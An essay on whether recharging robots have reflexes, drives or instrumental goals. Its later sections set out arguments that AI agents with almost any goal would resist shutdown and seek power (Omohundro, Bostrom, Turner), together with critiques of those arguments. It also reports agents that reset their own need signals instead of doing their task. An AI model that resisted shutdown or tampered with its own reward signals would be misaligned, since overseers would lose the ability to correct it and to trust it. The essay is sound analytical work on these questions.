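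In the normal arena, the two kinds of robot did not follow obviously different paths. Those evolved without noise drove in straight lines and turned when they came to a wall. Because the arena never changed, this took them back to the charger at regular intervals. When Seth removed the walls, the robot he tested could not turn at all.

Recordings from the networks were consistent with this. In the robots evolved without noise, the hidden units responded almost entirely to the proximity sensors. In the robots evolved with noise, they also responded strongly to light, the floor sensor and the battery. Seth checked this by feeding short bursts of activity into different inputs while keeping the rest quiet. A significantly larger share of the hidden units responded to light and to an empty-battery signal in the robots evolved with noise than in those evolved without it.

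The robots evolved without noise are the clearest case of recharging as a reflex. Like the hypothetical sweeping robot, they had a battery input, but it had little effect on them. A test that exposes a reflex has to disturb the cue the robot actually uses, which was the walls for these robots and the lamp for the sweeper. If an experimenter moved only the lamp, these robots would presumably go on recharging as before, and might appear to have found the charger despite a misleading cue.

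The test with the light off is misleading in a similar way. The charger was still there, so the simple robots, whose paths hardly changed, presumably kept crossing it. The robots with more sophisticated controllers circled in the dark. Anyone who judged the robots by survival in this test alone would credit the wrong ones with concern for their batteries.

Both kinds of robot had batteries that drained in the same way, and both lost the same points for running flat, yet only one kind evolved to use its battery reading. The risk of running out of power is therefore not enough to produce a controller that monitors its power. In this experiment, an unpredictable world was also needed. Seth suggests that high noise made the simple strategy unworkable, so the robots evolved the more complex one directly. This would also explain why evolution was faster with noise than without it. We can't tell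 which kind of noise mattered most, since he changed all of them together.

Noise also made a difference on real robots. Controllers from the noisy simulation worked on physical Kheperas without adjustment, in an improvised arena with wooden walls and a flashlight balanced at one corner. The robots very occasionally hit a wall, but they usually recovered and still reached the charger. They also circled when the light was off and lingered when the charger was missing. Controllers from the noise-free simulation did not work well on real robots. Seth had expected this from *Noise and The Reality Gap*, in which Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulation of the Khepera to test whether careful use of noise would help controllers carry over to the physical machine.

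### A map, or a mixture of senses?

In Seth's tests, the noise-evolved robots behaved much like Floreano and Mondada's, whose controllers had evolved on a physical robot and so had faced real noise from the start. Seth says in a footnote that he draws different conclusions about the network, but he does not spell out the disagreement. Floreano and Mondada had credited their robot with an internal representation of the arena. Seth describes hidden units that combine input from several senses into a movement, and he does not mention a map.

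His account is simpler, and it is enough to explain the behavior in his tests. A robot that heads for the light when its battery is low will reach the charger from many places without representing the charger's location. It will also stay near the lamp if someone removes the charger. Seth calls this "searching", but there is a simpler explanation. The battery never refills, so the robot's low-battery approach to the light never switches off.

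However, Seth did not repeat the point-by-point recordings on which Floreano and Mondada based their map. His results show that his robots' behavior can be explained without a map, but not that the 1996 network lacked one.

Seth's evidence about the battery is also less direct than theirs. His behavioral tests changed the surroundings but not the battery, so the evidence that his robots used their battery readings comes mainly from the hidden units. A unit can respond to a burst on the battery input without having much effect on the wheels. The circling in the dark does suggest that the robots switched behavior at some level of charge, because they began with fairly straight paths. Still, the 1996 experiment's comparison of full and nearly empty batteries is better evidence for gating than anything in the simulation.

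Seth uses this experiment in a broader argument in a later paper, *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* (2002). He defines behavior as an interaction between an agent and its surroundings that an observer picks out and names. The mechanism is what happens inside the agent, and it need not resemble the observer's description. He borrows an example from Herbert Simon, who imagined an ant crossing a beach. The ant follows one rule, turning right if a clump of sand is on its left and left if one is on its right. Its path looks very complicated to someone who can't see the clumps, but the complexity comes from the beach.

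"Returning to the charger" is an observer's description. It refers to the moments when the robot crosses a black patch that matters to the experimenter. For the robots evolved without noise, those moments were no different from any others along their route. In *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment*, Seth (2000) reports a similar lesson from models of foraging and choice, where very simple mechanisms produced behavior that researchers had thought might need complex ones.

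A simple mechanism is not always the right guess, however. Half of the robots in the 1998 tests had the more complex kind, so an observer who assumed that all of them were following walls would have been wrong about six of them.

### Is a battery-dependent switch still a reflex?

Someone who favors a richer reading could correctly reply that, under the definition given earlier, a robot that changes course when its battery is low is showing more than a reflex. Claim 1 is false of the 1996 Khepera, as the full-versus-empty test shows, and probably false of the noise-evolved robots too.

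What this leaves standing is the claim about the arena. The simplest gated controller has one rule for a full battery and another for a low one:

*u* = *f*₁(*x*) when the charge is above some level, and *u* = *f*₂(*x*) when it is below.

Each rule is a reflex. The first might be "drive straight and turn at walls", and the second "steer toward the light". The robot would explore while it was charged and return to the charger when its battery was low. If the second rule turned the wheels when no light was in range, the robot would circle in the dark. But if the lamp no longer marked the charger, the robot would drive to the lamp on a low battery and run flat there, much as a reflex robot would. Nothing in the controller represents the charger itself or other ways of getting power.

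The real controllers may be more complex, as the 1996 robot's memory suggests. But the tests with the light off, the charger missing or the battery low do not rule out a controller with just two reflexes and a switch, perhaps with a short memory.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter either. Physiologists call the knee jerk a reflex even though it gets stronger when a person clenches their teeth. If influence from elsewhere in the body disqualified a response, few animal responses would count as reflexes. But the knee jerk is more like the tortoise's behavior, in which a low battery changes the strength of a response, than the Khepera's, in which a signal selects between two opposite responses.

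A similar switch also appears in behavior unrelated to recharging. The e-puck that drove toward a light before a clap and away from it afterward switched on a remembered sound instead of a battery level. If switching between two responses were enough to give a robot the goal of staying powered, it would be hard to explain why the e-puck did not have the goal of reaching darkness.

The battery switch does differ from the clap switch, because it is part of a feedback loop. Low charge turns it on, the movement that follows usually restores the charge, and the restored charge turns it off again. Driving away from the light, by contrast, does not undo the clap. This loop, more than the switching itself, is the reason to compare a low battery with hunger.

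## Whether a low battery acts as a drive, as hunger does

A thermostat has the same kind of feedback loop. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and off once the heating has warmed the room. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* uses a thermostat to explain homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions near their best values. But few people would say that a thermostat hungers for warmth, so a feedback loop alone isn't enough to make a low battery resemble hunger.

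### What psychologists meant by a drive

The American psychologist Clark Hull gave the idea of a drive its best-known form in 1943. As Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a need in Hull's theory is a departure of the body's internal state from its best value, and a drive is the process that links the need to behavior that can relieve it. Hull thought that outcomes were rewarding because they reduced a drive, and that the strength of a response was the product of habit and drive. A rat should therefore barely press a lever for food if it is well trained but has just eaten, or if it is starving but has never learned what the lever does.

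Carl Warden had already tried to measure drives by putting an electrified grille between a rat and food, water or a mate. He counted how many times the rat crossed the grille to measure how much discomfort it would accept to reach each.

In the 1950s, the ethologist Robert Hinde criticized the concept of a drive. Some of his colleagues pictured a drive as energy that builds up like water in a tank and drains away when the animal acts. Hinde pointed out that animals often stop because of what they perceive. A bird may stop building because it is sitting in a finished nest, whether or not it has used up any of this energy. He also objected to treating each drive as a single cause. Experimenters can measure thirst by how much a rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water. These measures don't always rise and fall together, as they should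 if one drive controlled them all.

Explaining recharging by a drive is also circular if our only evidence for the drive is that the robot recharges. The word "drive" becomes useful when one internal quantity accounts for several different behaviors.

With that in mind, we can define a drive as an internal state, set by a bodily deficit, that changes what an agent seeks and subsides when the deficit is made good. A robot with a drive for charge should show these marks:

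- **It depends on a deficit.** Lowering the charge, with everything else the same, makes the robot more inclined to recharge.
- **It subsides.** The inclination fades once the battery is full.
- **It trades off against other demands.** The robot gives up more work, or accepts more trouble, to recharge when its battery is lower.
- **It can recruit more than one means.** A hungry rat will press a lever, run a maze or dig. A robot should likewise be able to use a wall socket or a spare battery pack, provided it can detect them and has had a chance to learn what they do.

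A thermostat, like a drive, responds to a deficit and stops once the deficit is corrected, but it has no competing goals to weigh and only one way to warm the room. Requiring that a drive work through several means is also the best protection against circular explanation, because a single internal state then explains behaviors that otherwise have little in common.

### Dividing time between work and fuel

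A robot that must work and find its own fuel has much the same problem as an animal that must fit feeding around everything else. In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997), the ethologist David McFarland and Emmet Spier called the alternation between working and refueling a "basic cycle". They showed that a robot could manage this cycle with a simple rule based on how large each deficit is and how strong a cue the robot has that relief is available.

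In a common form of the rule, the robot multiplies the two,

tendency = deficit × cue,

and acts on the largest product. Suppose that a robot is at 70 percent charge right beside its charger. Its fuel deficit is 0.3 and the cue is 0.9, which gives 0.27. It is also behind on its work, with a deficit of 0.5, but the work site is some way off and the cue is only 0.4, which gives 0.20. The robot tops up its battery while it is there, as an animal might eat food it happens to pass.

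The same rule can leave a robot stranded. If the charger is far away and its cue is 0.2, a fuel deficit of 0.9 gives a product of only 0.18, so the robot keeps working with a tenth of its charge left. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, criticize the rule for taking no account of the future or of the cost of switching between activities. Some social robots use a sum instead of a product. The motivation to act is zero while a drive is below some level, and above it is the drive plus a term for what the robot can currently detect. A nearly empty battery then has a large effect on motivation even when no charger is in sight.

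Wawerla and Vaughan worked out when a robot should stop working if its owner values the work and prefers it done sooner. They found only two sensible policies, which are to work until the robot has just enough energy to get back to the charger or to work until it runs flat.

Whether a robot should recharge or keep working until it stops for good depends on how quickly the work loses value. Suppose a robot can work for an hour on each charge, and a full cycle of working, traveling and charging takes two and a half hours. The trip back to the charger uses energy that could power another ten minutes of work. Count a minute of work done at the start as one unit of value. If work loses 1 percent of its value per minute of delay, the extra ten minutes are worth about 5 units and all the later cycles together about 13, so the robot should recharge. At 2 percent per minute, the extra ten minutes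 are worth about 2.7 units and the later cycles only 1.8, so the robot should keep working until it stops for good, which could make sense in a rescue.

The robot Wawerla and Vaughan describe trades work off against fuel with perfect rationality, and its battery level helps determine what it does. But they note that both the robot and its owner are indifferent to how long the robot lasts, which they consider a key difference between robots and animals.

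### Reward as a fall in drive

Hull's theory now has a mathematical version, homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define drive as how far the body's internal state is from a set point, and reward as the fall in drive that an outcome produces.

For a robot with only a battery to look after, let *h* be its charge, from 0 to 1, and let the set point be 1. If we use squared distance, the drive is

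*D*(*h*) = (1 − *h*)²,

and the reward for a charge of size *k* is

*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*).

The same charge of 0.3 is then worth very different amounts at different levels.

| Level before charging | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The charge is worth more when the robot is nearly empty because the distance is squared. Without squaring, it would be worth 0.3 in every row.

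The formula also produces a trade-off between working and conserving charge. Using 0.1 of the battery on a job lowers the reward by 0.01 at full charge, but by 0.15 at a charge of 0.3. If doing the job adds 0.05, a robot that maximizes only immediate reward will do it at full charge but not at 0.3.

Keramati and Gutkin's full version covers several needs at once:

*D* = (|*h*₁* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*),

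where the starred values are the set points. With suitable exponents (*n* > *m* > 1), a large deficit in one need reduces the value of relieving another, so water is worth less to an animal that is also very hungry. Under squared distance alone, the needs don't interact in this way.

They proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. If γ is the factor by which a reward loses value at each step, and the agent goes on indefinitely, the total is

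*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The starting drive *D*₀ is fixed, so an agent can get more reward only by making the later deviations smaller. Without discounting, it could let its battery fall almost to zero and lose no reward overall, as long as it recharged later, because recharging would restore all the reward lost while the battery drained.

A learning agent of this kind can also act before it has a deficit. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue and then ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to compensate in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response from the drive-reduction reward.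 A robot might similarly top up a nearly full battery before a long trip. So we should count predicted deficits as well as present ones when we look for a drive.

One objection is that people and animals often seek things that do their bodies no good. Reviewers at *eLife*, which published the paper, raised overeating and drug use as apparent violations of the theory. Keramati and Gutkin answer that an animal has to estimate from the taste how much a food will help it, well before the nutrients arrive, and that the estimate can be wrong. That is a plausible explanation for overeating very tasty food. If it is right, though, a drive can work normally and still lead an animal to harm itself.

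The formula also implies that a robot rewarded only for charge can do no better, once its battery is full, than to be switched off, assuming that this simply ends the sum of its rewards. With a full battery, its drive is zero, and nothing it does afterward can bring its total future reward above zero. Going back to work lowers its charge and makes the total negative, while being switched off on the charger leaves the total at zero.

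### Where the method stands

Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic reinforcement learning has spread from small models to deep learning agents that take images as input and control their movements continuously, and to at least one real robot. Agents learned to move as a side effect of regulating their internal states, because they had to travel to find resources. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents that minimized both homeostatic error and a penalty for movement showed signs of planning when resources were sparse.

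*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds that an agent of this kind should have a vulnerable body, meaning that the agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. A robot with a simulated battery like the one in the Khepera experiment lacks this vulnerability, because it can drive as well with one step of charge left as with fifty.

A pressing need can also affect what an agent perceives. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated forager that had to keep itself supplied with food and water for 60 steps. It relied on noisy signals about its body and could make one signal clearer only by making the others less clear. Agents that concentrated on whichever need seemed most urgent survived 41 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for agents that spread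 their attention evenly. Agents that concentrated on the least urgent need did worse than both. All of these agents used active inference, a related method in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers, so the result doesn't directly test drive-reduction rewards.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found that simulated agents rewarded for relieving artificial needs rarely solved their task when they could reset those needs directly. In the first task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs, for new views, for grasping things and for opening doors, and got a reward based on squared distance for relieving them. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 with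 the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents gave up the task for a smaller reward. Relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 in total, and Metoyer found solutions to the task that earned more on every layout checked. The best policy was to press the reset once or twice and then solve the task, but a standard learning algorithm failed to find it. In the first task, subtracting 0.1 points per press restored success in every run.

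A recharging robot could have the same problem if it could alter its own battery gauge. Setting the gauge to full would relieve the drive, but the battery would keep draining. Designers therefore have to make sure the reading a robot learns from reflects its actual charge.

Researchers also use the language of hunger for systems in which the comparison is fairly loose. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) treats a falling battery as a deficit signal like hunger, but combines it with the time elapsed on the mission, so urgency can rise because the robot is late, even if it has plenty of power.

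*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to test whether an agent is regulating its energy. In a simulated world of predators and prey, low energy would make the agent's actions weaker or less predictable, and eating would restore energy but give no direct reward. Experimenters would remove the effect of energy on action, or replace the moving prey with stationary food. An agent that kept chasing prey might be doing so for reasons unrelated to energy.

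### Recharging and collecting objects

A Khepera robot at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) came close to McFarland's cycle of work and refueling. Floreano and Urzelai describe the experiment in *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents*. They gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 40 to 60 seconds, depending on how much its motors ran. A charger under a lamp refilled the battery in 5 seconds.

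The controller consisted of separate modules for wandering, avoiding obstacles, following light and recharging. Each module had a small network that determined when it became active, and active modules could inhibit one another. The winning module controlled the robot for a short time. The experimenters programmed or trained each module's behavior beforehand, and evolution determined when each one took over.

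In the first stage, the robot earned points for moving around without hitting anything. A trial lasted at most 200 actions, about twice the life of the battery, and a robot that never recharged could score at most about 0.55. Within 20 generations, some robots were exploring and returning to the charger in time.

Floreano and Urzelai then added a gripper and modules for recognizing, grasping and releasing objects. The robot could now also earn half a point for picking up an object and another half for dropping it outside the arena. It could handle at most five objects in a lifetime that included one recharge. After a few more generations, the best robots were collecting objects and recharging when necessary.

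This is real work, and the robot had to interrupt it to recharge. However, it stayed at the charger until it was "satisfied" because the experimenters had programmed the recharging module, once in control, to keep the motors still until the battery gauge read full. Evolution did shape when recharging began, but Floreano and Urzelai don't report starting the robot from the same place with a full and a low battery, as the earlier Khepera experiment did. They also didn't vary the value of the objects to find out how much work the robot would give up for a charge.

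The robot described earlier that learned which color of lamp would charge it faced a more demanding trade-off. Its controller kept the battery charged while the robot also warmed itself in a separate area. It also met both needs when the charging station was in a hot place and the robot had to stay cool. That is a little like Warden's grille, with heat in place of the shock. Learning which lamp to use is also a step toward using more than one means to an end.

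### What rewarded the Cyber Rodents

Competition between needs is easier to look for in the Cyber Rodents, because they could mate as well as capture battery packs. They mated by exchanging "genes", the parameters of their control programs, through infrared ports. According to MIT Technology Review, a robot got a reward when it approached a battery pack or turned to face a potential mate. Doya said of the "lazy" robot, "It doesn't expend energy to get a reward". If that robot had a drive for charge, it should have become more active as its battery ran down.

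*Evolution of rewards and learning mechanisms in Cyber Rodents* (2011) describes a more elaborate reward scheme on the physical robots. The experimenters fixed the rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions. Evolution added rewards for seeing a battery pack and for seeing a potential mate.

Such a reward helps a robot learn because the robot gets feedback before it finds a battery. But it also means the robot might approach a battery pack because of how the pack looks. Offering it a dead pack of the same color would help show whether charge mattered. If the robot kept returning to the dead pack while its own battery ran down, the visual reward would be the better explanation.

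### When a mate comes before a battery

Elfwing and Doya (2014) studied the competition between charging and mating in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*. They simulated four Cyber Rodent robots in an arena 2.5 meters square, with between 4 and 16 batteries. Each robot body hosted 20 controllers that took turns. A controller lived for up to 1,200 steps (288 seconds), lost energy at every step, and died if its energy reached zero.

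Controllers reproduced by mating, with no explicit fitness function. The chance that a mating produced offspring rose in proportion to the controller's energy at that moment. A controller could therefore leave many offspring by mating often, or by mating less often with a fuller battery.

The robots learned how to reach batteries and mates during their lives, with a reward of 1 for capturing a battery and 1 for a successful mating. The battery reward was the same at any energy level, so it wasn't a drive-reduction reward in Keramati and Gutkin's sense. Energy came in through a separate network with five evolved weights, which chose between foraging and mating by calculating

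*y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*E* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*t* + *w*₄*f*.

Here *E* is the robot's energy, and *b*, *t* and *f* indicate how close it is to a battery, another robot's tail-lamp and another robot's face. The robot tried to mate if *y* was above zero and foraged otherwise. When *w*₁ is positive, the robot chooses mating if its energy is above a level that depends on what it can see.

After 1,000 generations, almost all the robots pursued a battery if that was all they could see, and a mate if they could see only another robot's face. They differed when they could see both a battery and the back of another robot. Some, which Elfwing and Doya call foragers, always went for the battery. Others, called trackers, followed the other robot and waited for it to turn around, as long as their energy was above a threshold. Of 70 evolved populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and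 9 were mixed.

In the best example of a mixed population, the trackers' typical threshold was 40 percent of full energy. They spent 58 percent of their lives foraging and 22 percent waiting for mates, while the foragers spent 78 percent foraging and almost no time waiting. A population of only trackers produced about 20 offspring per individual, and a population of only foragers produced about 16.

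We can now compare these robots with the earlier ones.

| Robot | More inclined to charge when low | Stops when charged | Trades off against another demand | Uses more than one means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| EPFL object collector | Apparently | Yes, by a programmed rule | Interrupts its work, but no one varied the stakes | No |
| Cyber Rodent tracker | Yes, when it has to choose | Partly | Yes, against mating | No |

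The trackers are the strongest candidates for having a drive that competes with another demand. They choose a battery over a possible mate when their energy is low, and the mate when it is high. Their drive is still limited, because a tracker with plenty of energy will pursue a battery if nothing else is in view, and because batteries are its only source of energy.

### A drive for charge without a drive to survive

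Regulating energy often keeps a robot in operation, but the mating study shows why one can occur without the other. Some researchers treat the two as the same thing. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), for instance, describes robots that regulate their internal energy as "prioritizing actions that ensure the robot's continued operation".

All of Elfwing and Doya's robots died when their energy reached zero, yet they evolved very different thresholds for turning away from a battery. In the final generation of the mixed population, some trackers typically turned away with only 22 percent of their energy left, others did so only once they had 48 percent, and the foragers never did. They all faced the same danger of running flat but differed in how they converted energy into offspring. The foragers kept their energy high, which made each mating more likely to succeed, while the trackers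 accepted slightly lower energy to gain more control over when they mated.

If the risk of death had set these thresholds, we might also expect robots to be more cautious where batteries were scarce. Elfwing and Doya found no effect of the number of batteries on which strategies evolved. This is weaker evidence, because robots may rarely have run flat even with only four batteries in the arena.

A tracker waiting for a mate still went back to the battery once its energy fell below the threshold, and staying alive gave it more chances to mate. But its controller contained nothing about staying alive as such, only an energy level, some distances and a set of weights that evolution had tuned for producing offspring. The tracker's drive for charge was real in the sense that its energy level changed what it sought, but mating could still take priority over that drive while a battery was in plain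 view.

Designers can directly change how a robot ranks its needs. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes an artificial agent modeled on desert lizards that balances temperature, energy, hydration, security and mating. It also describes a "cautious" version that puts security first. Both versions have a drive for energy, along with other needs that affect their behavior, but the designers chose the order of those needs.

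Natural selection shaped hunger in animals to serve reproduction, which is a good reason not to assume that hunger is a self-preservation drive either. An animal can eat because it is hungry without having any idea of death. Pacific salmon feel real hunger at sea, but they stop feeding when they migrate upriver to spawn, and they die soon afterward.

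## Recharging as a means to other goals

A driver fills her tank before a long trip because she expects to need the gasoline, not because she craves it. She wouldn't bother if she were driving the car to a scrapyard. A robot could likewise recharge because it needs power for a task, without anything like hunger or concern for its own survival.

Several writers on AI argue that a capable agent with almost any goal would keep itself running as a means to that goal. The argument concerns agents that can foresee what happens when the power runs out. It is much less clear that the argument applies to a robot like the Khepera, whose whole controller consisted of 102 numbers, even though recharging certainly helped that robot's score.

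### Why most goals need a working agent

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more games, so it will act to prevent that. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites an even shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

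Omohundro makes a similar argument about resources. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy, so agents with very different goals have reason to collect them. For a battery-powered robot, the two arguments largely coincide, because charge is both a resource and what keeps the robot running.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but they differ from the drives that psychologists compare to hunger. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects to the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An agent of the kind Omohundro describes could have a full battery, feel no deficit, and still set off for a charger because it will need to recharge tomorrow.

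Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument applies to self-preservation only if the agent's final goal extends into the future and the agent can advance that goal by continuing to exist. The agent must also recognize this, which Bostrom thinks is more likely the more intelligent it is.

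He adds that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular body. The same would be true of a sweeping robot whose only goal was clean floors, if it could hand its work to an identical robot with a full battery. It could then let its own battery run out.

### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the idea mathematically. It models the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

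A small example shows how their main result works. Suppose a robot's battery is nearly flat. If the robot doesn't recharge, it shuts off permanently. If it does, it can go to any of three rooms and stay there forever. Counting "off", there are four possible outcomes. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and only 6 give the highest reward to "off". A robot that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will therefore recharge in the other 18 cases.

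Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favor the larger set of final options as favor the smaller. A shutdown state usually leads nowhere else, so most rearrangements favor avoiding it. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, avoiding immediate death from a ghost is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

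"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as roughly how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards in the robot example are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off is worth 1/2 on average. The best of the three rooms is worth 3/4 on average, so recharging, which keeps the rooms available, counts as seeking power.

The assumptions matter a good deal for recharging. The robot in the example maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future, so losing a few steps at the charger doesn't lower that average. Turner and colleagues also have a theorem for agents that value early reward more than late reward, but it requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one that is identical except for the names of the states. A robot that must charge before reaching the rooms doesn't meet this condition,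 because going flat involves no such delay.

The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent always knows what state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are rarely like this and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions in which changing a setting, such as the reward function, changes which outcome the agent pursues. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to learned policies "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on.

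That qualification excludes much of what happens inside an evolved robot. The Khepera's network received no reward function, so to redirect it toward another outcome, Floreano and Mondada would have had to run evolution again with a different score. The theory may describe the evolutionary process, which did respond to the score, but that doesn't mean it describes the network.

### Objections about cost and counting

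The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that something is useful to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, a recharge that took no time could hardly hurt a working robot, but real recharging takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the robot could do with that time.

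Gallow also calculates what an agent with random desires would do. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. The count in the robot example would also split evenly if recharging led to only one room. Staying on has an advantage because it allows further choices, and Gallow agrees that random desires favor acts that lead to more choices.

But Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias toward self-preservation. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also finds a bias toward plans that leave less to chance, which can work against the bias toward more choices. He was asked on a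 forum which bias would be stronger in a particular case, and said he had no idea.

Tarsney defends part of the original thesis. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which has much the same effects as being dead. Survival therefore keeps open the outcomes death would have produced and adds others. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly adds possibilities. If the option adds possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. This result is compatible with the roulette case, because Gallow's safe player stays alive but gives up its later choices.

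Tarsney's argument is strongest when an agent can survive without giving up other options. He concedes that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. A robot that leaves its work to recharge gives up what it could have done in that time, so recharging does not simply add to its options.

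Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the counting. He is mainly concerned with whether advanced AI would disempower humanity, but one of his objections applies equally to a robot and its charger. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent might do nothing but count sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorems then imply that most reward functions favor going there.

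The robot example has the same weakness. Suppose the robot can choose which of four standby lights stays on when its battery runs out. There are now seven final states, four of them "off", and an off state gets the highest reward in four-sevenths of the arrangements. It would be odd to expect the added lights to make a robot stop recharging. One can reply that the lights don't affect anything a robot would plausibly value. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons the counting argument, because it relies on knowing something about what the agent values.

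Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by rearranging rewards, because an actual agent has its values for particular reasons. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This matters for recharging because staying on helps a robot's present goal only if the robot still has that goal later.

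The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider it an open question how much force the thesis has, and note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of the agent's goals. We do know how a recharging robot is scored, and that it earns nothing with a flat battery. If the robot pursued its score and understood how its charge affected that score, it would have a reason to recharge whenever the extra work this allowed was worth more than the time lost. This follows without a theorem about random goals, but we still need to know whether the robot pursues its score at all.

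### Selected as useful or chosen as useful

"The robot recharges as a means to its score" can mean that evolution or training kept the behavior because recharging raised the score. It can also mean that the robot recharges because something inside it registers that charge leads to something else.

The first claim is about the past and can be true even of a pure reflex. Selection kept the controllers of Seth's wall-following robots partly because they recharged, though nothing in those controllers registered a connection between charge and points.

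The second claim is about the controller, and it could be true in at least two ways. The controller might include a model, a part that predicts the results of an action. The robot could then choose to drive to the charger because the model predicts that doing so would let it work for longer. Alternatively, the controller might have a learned value, a number that training assigns to an action as an estimate of the reward that will follow.

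A learned value contains much less knowledge. Suppose a robot in training usually has 50 steps left when its battery gets low. Recharging then earns it 44 points on average, and working until the battery runs flat earns 10. The robot learns these two values and picks the action with the larger one. The 44 reflects that charge leads to points, but it does not record why recharging earned more. If conditions change, the robot will keep using the old value until further experience corrects it.

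Recharging can also be an end for a robot even if it evolved as a means to reproduction. In Elfwing and Doya's simulated Cyber Rodents, evolution favored capturing batteries because energy helped the robots leave offspring. But the learning algorithm gave the same reward for a captured battery whether or not it led to anything else. Showing that these robots treated charge as a means would require evidence that they stopped seeking it when it was no longer useful.

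### A robot whose work is about to end

If a robot can predict that its work will soon end, it has a reason not to recharge. Suppose it earns 1 point for each step it works and has 10 steps of charge left. Recharging takes 6 steps, during which it earns nothing, and provides enough power for the rest of the job. If *n* steps remain and *n* is at least 10, working until the battery runs out earns 10 points, and recharging earns *n* − 6. Recharging therefore earns more only if *n* is greater than 16.

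With 14 steps left, the robot earns 10 points by working until its battery dies and 8 by recharging. If its only goal is work, it should let the battery die. The choices tie at 16 steps, and recharging earns more only when more than 16 remain. The 14-step case illustrates Gallow's distinction. An instant recharge would add 4 points, so charge is still useful, but not useful enough to justify spending 6 steps to get it.

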